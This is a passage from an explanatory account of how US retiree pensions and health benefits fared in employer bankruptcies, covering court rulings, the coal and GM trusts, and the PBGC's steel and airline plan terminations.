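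Cacace and Hirschhorn, in *Third Circuit Concludes that Employees' Unvested Retiree Benefits Are Protected*, warned that the ruling could lead employers to end their plans early, for fear that they couldn't end them in bankruptcy. The 180-day rule only partly prevents this, because an employer that expects financial trouble can cancel the benefits a year before filing for bankruptcy, while it is still solvent.

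### Union contracts and cover for life

The size of a retiree's claim in a bankruptcy, and the retiree's position afterwards, depend on what the employer promised. Many union contracts provided health cover for retirees without stating how long it would last. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, tended to infer that the parties intended lifetime cover. It treated retiree benefits as delayed pay for past work, and saw further support for the inference when a contract gave health cover to people who qualified for a pension. Lawyers called this the *Yard-Man* inference, after an earlier case.

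The Supreme Court rejected the Yard-Man inference in 2015 in a case about M&G Polymers. *Supreme Court Cuts Down Yard-Man Inference in Retiree Health Benefit Disputes* (Cary and Mendel, 2015) explains that the company had agreed to make "a full Company contribution" towards the cost of retirees' health care. A related provision described benefits "for the duration of the agreement." When the agreement ended, M&G told retirees they would have to pay part of the cost.

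In *M&G Polymers USA, LLC v. Tackett* (2015), all nine Supreme Court justices held that courts must read union contracts on retiree health benefits by the ordinary rules, without presuming that the benefits last for life, according to SCOTUSblog. The Sixth Circuit had been "placing a thumb on the scale" in favour of retirees, a phrase quoted in Frantz Ward's *Supreme Court Expands Employers’ Right to Modify Medical Benefits for Union Retirees*. Littler reports that some of the justices suggested in a separate opinion that a contract might still point to lifetime cover if, for example, it ties health care to the receipt of a pension or continues it for a surviving spouse until death or remarriage.

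Three years later, a case against CNH, a maker of farm and construction equipment, showed how hard it had become for retirees to win such claims. A 1998 agreement provided health cover to employees who retired under the company's pension plan, while other cover, such as life insurance, ended at retirement. The whole agreement expired in 2004. Retirees sued for a ruling that their health cover had vested for life, according to Justia's *CNH Industrial N. V. v. Reese* (2018). The Sixth Circuit sided with them even after the M&G decision, and the Supreme Court reversed it without hearing argument. The Court held that the only reasonable reading was that the health cover ended with the agreement, and quoted a dissenting judge who had called the Sixth Circuit's analysis "*Yard-Man* re-born," according to McGuireWoods' *Supreme Court Again Rejects Sixth Circuit Finding of Lifetime Retiree Medical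 Benefits*.

Someone who retired from CNH in May 1999 at 58 had health cover for life under the old reading, but under the new one it ended at 63, two years before Medicare starts. The Supreme Court's rule is easier to apply, and unions can still bargain for an explicit lifetime promise. But the rule is harsher on people who had already retired. Unions in the Sixth Circuit's states may have seen little need for explicit wording while courts there were willing to infer a lifetime promise, and retirees cannot renegotiate.

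### Charging the rest of the coal industry

Coal miners had a different kind of protection because their union, the United Mine Workers, negotiated a single contract with many employers. When one company failed, Congress could ask the others to pay. Rapaport calls former miners "orphan" retirees when their own employer can no longer pay for the benefits due under the shared contract.

The Coal Act of 1992 created two funds for these orphans. One covered those who had retired by July 20, 1992, and the other covered those who retired between then and September 30, 1994. Surviving companies that had signed the union's contracts had to pay premiums, and so did related companies. The second fund adjusts its premiums every year to match expected health costs, so it keeps up with medical inflation better than the first.

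Solvent companies can object that they are paying for people who never worked for them. One failure may also lead to another. If ten coal companies each have 1,000 retirees whose care costs $5,000 a year, each company pays $5 million a year. If four of them close, the other six have to cover all 10,000 retirees at about $8.3 million each, which may push the weakest towards bankruptcy. In a shrinking industry, the number of companies that can pay may fall faster than the number of retirees.

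The Coal Act did not protect the health benefits of miners who retired after September 1994. The union and the employers set up a third fund for miners in this group whose former employers no longer covered them, but they negotiated its contributions, and nothing ensured that the money would cover the promised care.

### The General Motors trust

In 2007, General Motors and the United Auto Workers (UAW) agreed to put money aside instead, moving the company's retiree health debts to a voluntary employees' beneficiary association (VEBA), a trust that can hold assets for health benefits. The company can never take back its payments to the trust. In return, it normally owes nothing more once it has made the agreed payments, and the trustees decide what benefits the trust can afford.

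The trust was meant to last 80 years. One analyst projected that GM's contributions would cover about 68 percent of the present value of its costs over that time. Closing the gap would require good investment returns, low medical inflation or smaller benefits. In the earlier formula, f + (1 − f) × c, f rises from zero to about 0.68 and c falls to zero, as under Studebaker's pension agreement.

GM entered Chapter 11 in June 2009, before the trust had taken over. The old company had large debts and no cash flow, so the union accepted shares in the new company that bought its best assets. On January 1, 2010, when the trust became responsible for retirees' health care, it held:

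| Asset | Amount |
|---|---|
| Investments | $14.5 billion |
| Preferred shares in the new GM | $6.5 billion (face value) |
| A note, or promise of payment | $2.5 billion (face value) |
| Common shares in the new GM | 17.5 percent of the company |

Nobody could reliably price the common shares because they did not yet trade publicly. Even without them, the preferred shares and the note made up $9 billion of $23.5 billion, or 38 percent. The trust was supposed to make retirees independent of GM, but much of its money depended on the new company doing well. The union had little choice, since the alternative to shares was probably a smaller payment.

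The new GM survived, and the trust gradually sold down its stake, which fell to 9.2 percent of the company by 2014. By then the trust had paid for retirees' health care for more than four years. But in 2011 the union and the company had agreed that up to 10 percent of workers' profit-sharing money could go to the trust. Rapaport also thought five years was too short to judge a fund designed to last 80.

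How well a VEBA works depends on how much money goes into it, and that depends on bargaining power. Salaried retirees of Delphi, a parts maker that GM had spun off, had no union and no members still at work who could strike. Delphi made a single payment of $8.75 million to their VEBA in 2009. The trust's largest later source of money was a temporary federal programme.

### Patriot Coal

Peabody Energy, a large coal producer, created Patriot Coal in 2007 by spinning off some of its mines, which reduced the present value of Peabody's retiree health debts by $637.6 million. A year later Patriot bought Magnum Coal, which had been separated from another producer, Arch Coal, in a similar way. When Patriot entered Chapter 11 in July 2012, it had about three times as many retirees as active workers and owed more than $1.6 billion in retiree health benefits. Most of those retirees had earned their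 benefits at Peabody or Arch.

If these had been pension debts, the PBGC could have pressured Peabody before the spin-off or pursued it afterwards. No agency had such powers over health benefits.

Patriot proposed to end its retirees' health coverage entirely. After the hearing required by Section 1114, the bankruptcy court found the debt "astronomical" and allowed the company to reject both its union contract and its promises to retirees. The union threatened to strike, and Patriot began negotiating contributions to a new VEBA.

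Most of the leverage over Peabody came from its agreement, at the time of the spin-off, to keep paying for the health benefits of some of the retirees it transferred. The bankruptcy court ruled that Peabody could stop, but an appellate panel reversed the ruling, and Peabody settled. It agreed to pay the VEBA $310 million between 2014 and 2017, a little less than half of the health debt it had moved off its books in 2007 and about a fifth of what Patriot owed when it failed.

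## 2001–2004: the steel bankruptcies

LTV, the steelmaker whose first bankruptcy led to the Supreme Court's 1990 ruling on follow-on plans, was liquidating when its pension plans ended in March 2002. The plans of two other bankrupt steelmakers, National Steel and Bethlehem Steel, ended that December. The three companies' plans caused the PBGC's three largest losses up to then. According to GAO's *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation* (2003), a report by Congress's auditors, the insurer's yearly losses rose from $705 million in 2001 to $9.3 billion in 2002, and steel companies caused 80 percent of the 2002 losses.

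By the end of 2002, the steel industry accounted for more than 40 percent of all claims on federal pension insurance but only 2 percent of the workers covered, according to PBGC's *Federal Pension Insurer Moves to Protect Benefits of 35,000 at National Steel* (2002).

### Why steel was exposed

Steelmakers had far more pensioners than workers. Of the 82,000 members of LTV's plans, 53,000 had already retired, according to PLANSPONSOR's *LTV Dumps Pension Liability on PBGC* (2002). Bethlehem paid pensions to about 75,000 retirees and surviving spouses, according to the Tribune-Review's *Bethlehem Steel says U.S. takes over pension* (2002). Its plan had about 95,000 members, so at most 20,000, or about a fifth, still worked there. By comparison, active workers made up 53 percent of members across all insured plans in 2000.

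A company has to make up a pension shortfall from its current earnings. Bethlehem Steel's shortfall eventually reached $4.3 billion, or at least $215,000 for each remaining employee.

The funding rules had also given employers a long time to pay for pensions credited for past work. Until 1974, the rules let them pay only the interest on that debt. Even in 2002, an employer that raised pensions could spread the cost over 30 years.

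Steel plans also promised shutdown benefits. At the large mills that made steel from iron ore, workers as young as 42 whose plant closed could begin drawing the full pension normally due at 62, plus $400 a month until they reached that age (PBGC Office of Inspector General, *PBGC Lawfully Terminated the National Steel Plans, but Accepted Poor Quality Work*, 2013). They kept the early pension even if they found another job in a steel mill.

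At 5 percent interest, a pension of $1,500 a month from age 62 has a present value of about $125,000 for a 50-year-old who will live to 82. If the plant closes and the pension starts at once, that rises to about $287,000. The supplement adds $43,000, though the PBGC generally did not guarantee supplements.

Employers paid no insurance premium for shutdown benefits and did not have to fund them until a plant closed, when they could least afford to.

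### What the three largest terminations cost

| | LTV | National Steel | Bethlehem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date the plans ended | March 31, 2002 | December 6, 2002 | December 18, 2002 |
| Members | 82,000 | 35,000 | 95,000 |
| Assets | $2.2 billion | $1.3 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Pensions owed | $4.4 billion | $2.8 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Shortfall | $2.2 billion | $1.5 billion | $4.3 billion |
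| Shortfall that fell on the PBGC | $1.9 billion | $1.1 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Benefits lost | $0.3 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.6 billion |

The LTV totals come from a March 2002 PBGC announcement, and the Bethlehem totals are PBGC estimates reported in PLANSPONSOR's *PBGC Takes On Its Biggest Liability Yet* (2002). The last row is the shortfall minus the PBGC's share, and it is rough because the agency kept revising that share. For Bethlehem, one PBGC table lists $3.9 billion, but the agency later put its loss at about $3.6 billion in its report for 2003. For National Steel, the inspector general puts the PBGC's share at $1.3 billion, which would reduce the lost benefits from 14 to 7 percent of the pensions owed.

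These losses were uneven. According to Shilling's *LTV CORP. Recent retirees face pension reductions*, nearly all hourly LTV workers who had retired by 1999 kept their whole pension, while more recent retirees lost part of theirs. The union had won a pension increase in 2000, but it had been in force for only one full year, so under the five-year phase-in, someone whose pension had risen by $100 a month kept $20 of the increase.

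The PBGC also calculated the pensions of National Steel's members from unreliable records. Its contractor audited the members' data and documents 14 times, and the inspector general found that all 14 audits fell short of professional standards. The PBGC promised in 2011 to correct any mistakes. By then it had paid National Steel's retirees more than $1.5 billion.

### Who paid for Bethlehem

International Steel Group (ISG) bought Bethlehem's mills for a reported $1.5 billion (IPE) without taking on Bethlehem's pension and health debts. The pension shortfall alone was almost three times that price, so probably no one would have bought the mills if they had to take on the pension plan too.

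Bethlehem Steel's pension fund covered 45 percent of the $7.8 billion it owed, and the PBGC covered another 47 percent. Members lost the remaining 8 percent. The PBGC usually recovers little from bankrupt employers, so most of its share came from its insurance fund.

Bethlehem had paid very little for this insurance. Its basic premium was $19 per member, or about $1.8 million a year. In 2001 it paid no extra charge for underfunding, because the official rules counted the plan as fully funded. The charge on a $4.3 billion shortfall would have been roughly $39 million.

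The sale kept the mills in business, but it put rivals that still paid their own retirees at a disadvantage. A pension expert warned GAO that if enough companies in a weak industry dropped their pension plans in bankruptcy, others might do the same to stay competitive. GAO saw the greatest future risks in the car and airline industries, and United Airlines later defaulted on even larger pension debts.

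Retirees also lost their company health coverage, which no insurer guaranteed. Section 1114 gave them a right to negotiate, but a company that was selling its mills would have no income to pay for the benefits, and the buyer had not agreed to pay for them.

A new federal tax credit paid 65 percent of the cost of health insurance for some retirees who were too young for Medicare, according to PLANSPONSOR's *PBGC Puts a Wrench in Bethlehem, International Steel Merger* (2002). If a policy cost $4,800 a year, the credit paid $3,120 and the retiree paid $1,680. The credit helped considerably, but retirees still had to find insurance, and what they paid rose with premiums, which tended to increase every year. Those over 65 had Medicare, which did not yet cover most prescription drugs.

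### The race to end a plan before a shutdown

At the time, the PBGC guaranteed shutdown benefits only if the plant closed before the pension plan ended. The inspector general describes the result as a race between companies closing their plants and the PBGC asking a court to end their pension plans. Her office put the PBGC's potential cost from these benefits at $202 million for LTV, $348 million for National Steel and $566 million for Bethlehem.

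The order of events made a large difference to workers with similar jobs. The PBGC paid shutdown benefits to workers at LTV's mining company in Minnesota. National Steel's miners there got none, because the PBGC ended their plan while the company was still operating. Members of Congress from Minnesota asked the inspector general to explain the disparity, and her office found that the PBGC had acted lawfully at National Steel and had documented its reasons.

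The United Steelworkers called the termination of National Steel's pension plans "both unnecessary and premature" and accused the PBGC of protecting itself instead of the workers, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Union, National Steel Question PBGC Intervention* (2002). When the PBGC announced the termination, it said the company had missed more than $150 million in required contributions, would make no more, and had no realistic way to keep the plans.

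Bethlehem and ISG also objected, because their deal depended on older workers accepting an early retirement offer, and ending the pension plan disrupted it. The PBGC expected that waiting to end the plan would add between $500 million and $1 billion to its claims. Early retirement suited ISG, which wanted fewer workers, and the workers, who wanted their pensions, but the PBGC would have paid much of the cost.

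Shutdown benefits could cost the PBGC far more than the rest of a plan's shortfall. WHX's plan covered workers at Wheeling-Pittsburgh Steel. PLANSPONSOR reported that the agency expected to lose about $65 million if it ended the plan immediately and as much as $378 million more if it waited.

### Republic Technologies

The main court ruling on this practice, the Sixth Circuit's *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. Republic Technologies International* (2004), involved a much smaller company, the steel bar maker Republic Technologies.

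Mergers in 1998 and 1999 created Republic and left it with $850 million in secured debt. Before the mergers, the Steelworkers had accepted lower wages, job losses and changes to health benefits in return for shutdown benefits. Under the "Rule of 65", a worker under 55 with at least 20 years of service could retire on a full pension after a shutdown if age and years of service added up to 65, so someone who had started at 25 would qualify at 45.

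Republic entered bankruptcy in April 2001. In the spring of 2002 it arranged to sell its main assets to a new company that planned to hire 2,500 of Republic's 4,000 employees but did not want the pension plans. Republic and the union agreed that the sale would count as a shutdown.

On June 12 the PBGC announced that it wanted the plans to end on June 14, two months before the sale closed on August 16. The union accepted that the plans had to end but asked for August 17, which would have added about $95 million to the PBGC's costs. At one of the two plans covering Steelworkers, shutdown benefits would have increased the plan's debts by more than half, reducing its funded share from 23 to 14 percent.

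The union argued that the PBGC was protecting its own finances at the expense of people who had relied on shutdown benefits. According to PLANSPONSOR, it also complained that the agency had allowed these benefits at LTV and at another steelmaker, CSC. In 2003 a federal district court ruled for the union. It reasoned that an employer's collapse normally triggers both the shutdown benefit and the end of the plan, so workers with the necessary age and service could reasonably expect to be paid. It added that the PBGC had not shown how the cost would harm its fund, which had a surplus of $7.7 billion in its latest annual report.

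The Sixth Circuit reversed the decision in October 2004. Following earlier courts, it first found the date when workers had reasonable notice that the plan would end, then chose whichever later date best served the PBGC. Once workers had notice, they could no longer count on earning new benefits. Their expectations had not been strong before then either, because the bankruptcy court did not approve the shutdown agreement until July. The Sixth Circuit also held that ERISA lets the PBGC end a plan to avoid an unreasonable increase in the agency's losses, and that the agency did not have to prove the effect on its whole fund. The Supreme Court let the ruling stand in March 2005, according to PLANSPONSOR's *High Court Lets Stand Shutdown Benefit Decision* (2005).

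The district court had a point about fairness, because workers had given up wages for a benefit that was worth little if the PBGC could always end the plan before a shutdown. But the union and Republic had agreed to call the sale a shutdown even though the buyer planned to keep most of the workforce, and neither would have paid for the early pensions. Some workers could have collected a pension while still earning a wage at the same mill. The argument from the PBGC's surplus was weaker, because by September 2002 the surplus had become a $3.6 billion deficit.

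According to PLANSPONSOR's *Appellate Court Shuts Down Shutdown Benefits Claim* (2004), the ruling cost about 2,500 former employees between $1,000 and $2,000 a month. That probably overstates what each of them lost, because $95 million divided among 2,500 people is $38,000 each, or about two years of payments at $1,500 a month.

The 2006 rule that ties the guarantee to the bankruptcy filing date largely ended these races.

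### How a plan reported as 97 percent funded fell to 45 percent

Bethlehem's own reports showed its plan 86 percent funded in 1992 and 97 percent funded in 1999. For 2002, the year the plan ended, the company still reported 85.2 percent, as GAO found in a later study. At termination the plan held 45 percent of what it owed. (GAO's later study gives 48.8 percent because it leaves out most of the benefits that nobody was going to pay.)

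Some of the gap came from different assumptions:

| | Bethlehem's reports | At termination |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 6.21 percent in 2001 | 5 percent |
| Retirement age of workers eligible for a full pension after 30 years | 62 | 55 |
| Value of assets | A smoothed value, which the rules let differ from the market price by up to 20 percent | Market price |

The PBGC calculated that lowering the interest rate from 6 to 5 percent increased the plan's debts by about 9 percent. The change in retirement age roughly doubled the cost of pensions for the workers it affected.

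Bethlehem's assumptions were legal and not absurd. At a company that stays in business, many people do work until 62, and smoothing asset values keeps required contributions from swinging with the stock market. But the figures assumed the plan would continue, and its members most needed to know what they would get if it ended. GAO had reported the problem a decade earlier, in 1992, when it examined 44 failed plans and found that their shortfalls were 58 percent larger than the plans' last reports had shown, partly because of steel shutdown benefits.

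The plan also suffered real losses. In September 2000 it had $6.1 billion in assets, about 73 percent of it in shares. Over the next year its assets fell by $1.5 billion, including $587 million paid out in pensions. GAO estimates that between 1999 and the end of 2002 the plan's assets fell by more than $2.5 billion and its debts grew by about $1.4 billion.

Bethlehem contributed about $3.0 billion to its pension plan between 1986 and 1996, more than the law required, and the excess gave it a credit against future contributions. It then contributed only $71.3 million from 1997 to 2001. In 2001 it would have owed $270 million, but it paid nothing because it had a credit of $711 million.

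The credit did not shrink when the fund's investments lost money. If a company paid in $1 million more than required and the shares bought with that money became worthless, the company could still deduct $1 million, plus interest, from a later contribution. LTV's plan for hourly workers ended with a shortfall of $1.6 billion and an unused credit of more than $1.0 billion.

GAO found that members of Bethlehem's pension plan received no notices of underfunding in the years just before the plan ended. The law required such notices only from plans that reported funding below a certain level.

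Bethlehem used up about $860 million of its credit between the start of 2000 and the end of 2002. If it had paid that amount in cash, and the money had kept its value, the plan would have been about 56 percent funded instead of 45 percent. But employers would have less reason to pay early if they could not count the extra money later. A narrower rule could have reduced the credit whenever the investments behind it lost value. That would have raised Bethlehem's bills just as it was running out of cash, and might have hastened its bankruptcy.

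## 2002–2013: the airline bankruptcies

United Airlines entered Chapter 11 in December 2002, the same month Bethlehem Steel's pension plan ended. By mid-2005 all four of United's plans had ended, and the PBGC put its loss on them at $6.6 billion, compared with about $3.6 billion for Bethlehem. Unlike Bethlehem, which sold its mills and went out of business, United kept flying and later became profitable, so its retirees could reasonably ask whether it had needed to drop their pensions.

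United, US Airways, Delta, Northwest and American were "legacy" airlines, which had developed before 1978, while the government still controlled fares and routes. They had many long-serving employees, strong unions and defined-benefit pensions. Newer airlines such as JetBlue paid less for labour and offered 401(k)-type accounts instead. From 2001 to 2004 the legacy airlines had operating losses of $28 billion.

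### How the airlines' plans ran short

According to GAO's *Commercial Aviation* (2005), the legacy airlines' pension plans went from a $700 million surplus in 1999 to a $21 billion deficit at the end of 2004. Share prices had fallen, and lower interest rates had raised the present value of the pensions owed. The airlines had also contributed little when they could afford more. In 2000 the airlines that the PBGC examined made profits of $4.1 billion and could have made $4.2 billion in tax-deductible contributions to their plans, but they paid in only about $136 million. Benefits also kept rising. United agreed in the spring of 2002 to raise its mechanics' pensions by 45 percent and went bankrupt before the end of that year.

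None of this broke the funding rules. In *Testimony of Bradley D. Belt* (2005), the PBGC's director told a House subcommittee that United had put no cash into its pilots' plan for 2000 to 2004, and that the rules had required none. Like Bethlehem, United used credits from earlier contributions, and its plan was fully funded on the official measure. When the plan ended, it held about half of what it owed. US Airways' pilots' plan was 94 percent funded on the official measure and 33 percent funded when it ended.

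### US Airways and the distress test

US Airways filed for bankruptcy in August 2002 and aimed to exit by the end of March 2003. Its actuaries expected the pilots' pension plan to need $1.66 billion over seven years, including $525 million in 2004 and $337 million in 2005. The company first tried to spread the shortfall over 30 years, which would have cost $122 million a year. The PBGC's lawyers concluded that the law did not allow this, and the tax authorities gave no encouragement about a waiver. An attempt to change the law failed in the Senate in January 2003, and eight days later US Airways gave notice that it would end the plan.

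Bankruptcy judge Stephen Mitchell held in *In Re US Airways Grp., Inc* (2003) that a company in Chapter 11 cannot pass the distress test just because its own proposal assumes the pension plan will end. The company must show that no reorganisation could succeed with the pension plan in place.

In practice, the answer depended on two sources of money. A federal board had approved a guarantee for $900 million of a $1 billion loan, and Retirement Systems of Alabama, which manages pensions for public employees, had agreed to invest $240 million. Both commitments relied on a business plan that assumed the lower, 30-year cost of the pilots' pensions, and the board wanted the pension problem resolved before it gave the guarantee. US Airways had found no other investors and was about to lose the company that processed its Visa and Mastercard sales, which brought in about half its ticket revenue.

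The pilots and retirees proposed alternatives, including a freeze of the pilots' plan and cuts to other workers' pensions. In Mitchell's view, the idea that mechanics and flight attendants, who earned far less, would give up benefits to save the pilots' pensions "verges on fantasy." He accepted that the pilots had reason to feel badly treated, since they had already given up more than any other group and theirs was the only one of the company's four plans that would end. But if the airline liquidated, the plan would end anyway and the active pilots would also lose their jobs. He approved the termination on condition that it did not violate the union contract, a question he left to arbitration. A federal appeals court affirmed the decision in an opinion by Judge Wilkinson.

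The comparison with liquidation is much more persuasive for active pilots than for retired ones. Mitchell acknowledged that retirees would be in the same position whether or not the airline survived. An exhibit at the hearing projected that one retiree's pension would fall from $211,871 a year to $68,775. US Airways proposed a replacement for active pilots only. It promised to pay $850 million over seven years into individual accounts for more than 3,700 of them, PLANSPONSOR reported.

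The test also depends heavily on what lenders will accept at one moment. One of the retirees' actuaries told the court he could "guarantee" that Congress would extend some temporary funding relief. The company more cautiously assumed that it would not, and its actuary calculated that an extension would save only $116 million over seven years. In April 2004 Congress went much further and let airlines postpone 80 percent of their catch-up contributions for 2004 and 2005, the two years that had worried US Airways most. The relief would only have delayed those payments, and no lender could have counted on it in March 2003. Still, the pilots lost their plan partly because the hearing took place a year before Congress acted.

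US Airways dropped its pilots' plan but was soon back in bankruptcy. In February 2005 the PBGC took over its remaining plans, at a further cost of $2.3 billion.

### Kaiser Aluminum and employers with several plans

While US Airways asked to end one pension plan and keep three, Kaiser Aluminum, which entered bankruptcy in 2002, asked to end six at once. The PBGC accepted that Kaiser could not afford the two largest, but wanted the court to judge each plan separately. The other four needed only about $12.8 million between 2004 and 2009, out of $230 million for all of Kaiser's plans. The bankruptcy court acknowledged that Kaiser could have kept as many as three of the four smaller plans, but let it end all six.

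The Third Circuit upheld that decision in July 2006. Judge Rendell's opinion in *In re Kaiser Aluminum Corporation* (2006) uses an example to show the difficulty of testing pension plans one at a time. A company has three plans that cost $20 million a year each, and it can afford $40 million in total. Each plan is unaffordable if the court assumes that the other two will continue, but affordable if it assumes that one of the others has already ended. The law does not specify which assumption to make or which plan to examine first. If the court tests the plans together, it only has to decide whether the company can afford $60 million. The company cannot, so all three may end.

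The PBGC objected that workers would then lose pensions for no economic reason. The company in the example could keep two plans, but it would be free to end all three and spend the $40 million on something else. Rendell acknowledged the tension, but thought it worse for a judge to choose which workers kept their pensions with no principle to go by. She also predicted that unions would be less willing to give up a plan if another group might keep theirs, and that more companies would therefore fail to reorganise.

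That prediction is plausible, though the opinion offers no evidence for it. A rule could also address the problem of choosing which plans to end, by requiring the company to end as few as possible or to start with the most expensive. The court thought writing such a rule was up to Congress. Without one, the company has most of the control. It can single out one group, as US Airways did, or include small plans that it could have afforded to keep.

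### United's settlement with the PBGC

In the summer of 2004, United announced that it would stop contributing to its pension plans while it was in Chapter 11. It said it could not raise the money to leave bankruptcy with the plans intact. The Los Angeles Times' *Federal Insurer to Take Over United Airlines Pension Plans* reports that the plans would have required $1.3 billion in 2005 and $4.4 billion over six years. United lost $1.6 billion in 2004.

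The pilots' union settled first, agreeing in December 2004 not to oppose the end of its members' pension plan. In return, the 6,600 active pilots would receive a new defined-contribution plan and $550 million in notes convertible into shares of the reorganised company, about $83,000 each. The agreement kept the old plan open until June 2005, so pilots would earn six more months of pension while United contributed nothing.

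The PBGC refused to pay for those six months and asked a court to end the plan as of December 30, 2004. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in *In re UAL Corporation* (2006). The extra benefits would have cost the PBGC about $84 million. The court called them a "bargaining chip" that United had offered at someone else's expense, and treated the deal as a case of moral hazard. When the union argued that $84 million was small compared with the plan's debts of several billion dollars, the court replied that any number looks small next to a much larger one.

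When the PBGC moved to take over the pilots' plan, it said its financial advisers believed United could afford at most three of its four plans, according to PLANSPONSOR's *PBGC Takes Over United Pilot Pension Plan* (2004). Less than four months later, it agreed to take over the other three. United's finances had probably worsened, since the average price of jet fuel rose from $1.15 a gallon in 2004 to $1.52 in the first part of 2005. The PBGC also feared that the bankruptcy judge would end the plans later anyway, after the PBGC's potential losses had grown.

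United and the PBGC signed the settlement on April 22, 2005. United would give the PBGC $1.5 billion in securities of the reorganised company. The PBGC would hold a single unsecured claim in place of separate claims against United's many affiliates, and United could not set up new defined-benefit plans for five years after it left bankruptcy. Judge Eugene Wedoff approved the agreement at a hearing on May 10. He said the "least bad" choice was the one that kept the airline operating and its employees paid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *United Airlines Cleared to Shed Pension Plans* (2005).

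Because of the settlement, no court ever decided whether United passed the distress test for its flight attendants' plan. On April 11, United had asked the bankruptcy court to release it from the flight attendants' contract and let it end their plan, but it withdrew the request after the judge approved the settlement. The PBGC then ended the plan under its own powers, which union contracts do not restrict. The flight attendants' union complained that United had avoided the bargaining process. The Seventh Circuit rejected the complaint in *UAL Corporation v. Assoc Flight Attende* (2005). Judge Manion wrote that Congress had provided both ways of ending a plan, and that the result was "not preordained" because the agreement only obliged the PBGC to consider ending this one.

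The union's case on that last point was stronger than the court acknowledged. PBGC itself wrote in a later statement that the settlement's basic terms "called for the termination of UAL's four pension plans."

These are the PBGC's figures from the time:

| Plan | Members | Assets | Pensions owed | Funded share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 14,100 | $2.8 billion | $5.7 billion | 49% |
| Ground employees | 36,100 | $1.3 billion | $4.0 billion | 33% |
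| Flight attendants | 28,600 | $1.4 billion | $3.3 billion | 42% |
| Management, administrative and public contact staff | 42,700 | $1.5 billion | $3.8 billion | 39% |
| Total | 121,500 | $7.0 billion | $16.8 billion | 42% |

The PBGC covered $6.6 billion of the $9.8 billion shortfall, and plan members lost the other $3.2 billion. The PBGC has since put the shortfall at more than $10 billion and valued what it received from United at about $1.6 billion. That is roughly 16 cents per dollar of the shortfall, somewhat more than the 10 cents it has usually recovered from failed employers.

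The PBGC also found that a contractor had valued the plans' assets badly, and it redid the valuation. In 2012 it announced that the first valuation had been 0.5 to 1 percent too low, depending on the plan. On $7 billion of assets, that is $35 million to $70 million, too little to change the overall outcome. The correction raised the benefits of 8,247 people, most of them by less than 1 percent.

### What United's workers and retirees lost

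Pilots made up 12 percent of the members but bore almost half the uninsured loss. The PBGC expected to cover $1.4 billion of the $2.9 billion shortfall in their plan, leaving the pilots to lose $1.5 billion, or about $106,000 each on average. The other 107,400 members lost $1.7 billion, or about $16,000 each on average.

Pilots' pensions were often larger than the PBGC's maximum guarantee, which for plans that ended in 2005 was $45,614 a year at 65 and $29,649 at 60. Federal rules at the time required airline pilots to stop flying at 60, when the maximum was about two-thirds of the age-65 amount. Many pilots also had 401(k) accounts, some of them large, which the end of the pension plans did not affect.

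*Pension Funding Problems Grow* (Kirchhoff, Armour and Woodyard, 2005) described Ray Brice, 62, who had retired from United two years earlier on a pension of $12,000 a month and expected it to fall to about $2,000. He had sold his plane, put his house up for sale and gone back to work as a safety director at another airline. His forecast, reported in May 2005 before the PBGC had calculated individual pensions, may have been too pessimistic. The plan still held half of what it owed, and a retiree whose pension exceeds the PBGC's guarantee can receive some of that money.

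The PBGC's estimates, which GAO published in 2005, show how much depended on whether someone had already retired:

| Group | Active workers facing any cut | Active workers losing 25% or more | Retirees facing any cut | Retirees losing 25% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 99% | 45% | 50% | 19% |
| Ground employees | 100% | 29% | 39% | 1% |
| Flight attendants | 74% | 65% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
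| Management, administrative and public contact staff | 93% | 84% | 26% | 2% |

Overall, 31 percent of retirees and 91 percent of active workers faced a cut. Retirees did better because the law gives them priority over active workers in the division of a plan's assets. Recent pension increases, such as the mechanics' 45 percent, were also only partly guaranteed.

The PBGC announced in 2012 that most people were receiving, or would receive, everything United had promised. This agrees with the earlier estimates for retirees but conflicts with those for people who were still working in 2005. The estimates used data from January 2005, and the PBGC's later calculations for individual workers may have turned out better, but the announcement gives no breakdown that would show whether they did.

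### Why the PBGC could not return the plans to United

United left bankruptcy on February 1, 2006, according to AviationPros' *Judge Upholds Termination Of United Airlines Pilots' Pension Plan* (2006). Once United was profitable, many people asked the PBGC to make the airline take back its pension plans. The law gives the PBGC that power, and the Supreme Court had upheld its use against LTV in 1990.

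The PBGC gave up its power to restore United's pension plans as part of the settlement, because United had told the agency that nobody would finance its exit from bankruptcy if the PBGC could later hand back about $10 billion in pension debt. The bankruptcy court approved the settlement, including this term, and the Seventh Circuit affirmed. The PBGC can therefore never restore the plans, however much United earns.

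The lenders' concern was reasonable, because investors in a reorganised airline need to know that its old debts will not return as soon as it does well. But under the waiver, members whose pensions had exceeded the guarantee shared in the recovery only through what the PBGC passed on from the securities it received. The PBGC could have asked for partial restoration, such as extra payments in years when United's profits passed a certain level. Lenders might have accepted such a limited claim, though they would probably have charged more for their loans.

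Retired pilots also tried to stop the termination of their plan. They argued that if American Airlines could afford a pension plan, so could United. In 2006 the Seventh Circuit called this argument "water under the bridge," because United and the pilots' union had already made a valid agreement to end the plan. The union had obtained $550 million for active pilots in that agreement, but nothing comparable for retirees.

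### Delta, Northwest and American

Delta and Northwest both filed for bankruptcy on September 14, 2005. The PBGC estimated that if their pension plans ended, Delta's would be short by $10.6 billion and Northwest's by $5.7 billion, and that the insurance fund would have to cover $11.2 billion of the total.

Both airlines had been asking Congress for more time to pay their pension contributions. In return they offered to freeze their plans, so that workers would keep the pensions they had earned but earn no more. American also wanted more time but opposed a freeze. Belt objected that such relief amounts to a loan from the pension plan to the company, with the PBGC as co-signer. If the airline later fails, the plan has less money than it would have had under the ordinary rules. The tax authorities had already granted Northwest a waiver that let it skip $454 million in contributions for 2004,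 on condition that it gave the PBGC a lien on aircraft, engines, routes and other assets. Other airlines had applied for similar waivers but dropped their applications when Congress gave them much the same relief in April 2004.

The Pension Protection Act of 2006 gave the airlines most of what they wanted. Other employers had seven years to pay off a pension shortfall, but an airline that froze its plan had 17. It could also calculate what it owed using an assumed interest rate of 8.85 percent, well above the market rates other employers had to use. An airline that did not freeze its plan had ten years, and a 2007 law let it use a rate of 8.25 percent.

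The interest rate helped at least as much as the extra time. Suppose a frozen plan holds $700 million and has to pay $100 million a year for 30 years.

| | Ordinary schedule, at 6 percent | Airline schedule, at 8.85 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Present value of the pensions | $1,376 million | $1,041 million |
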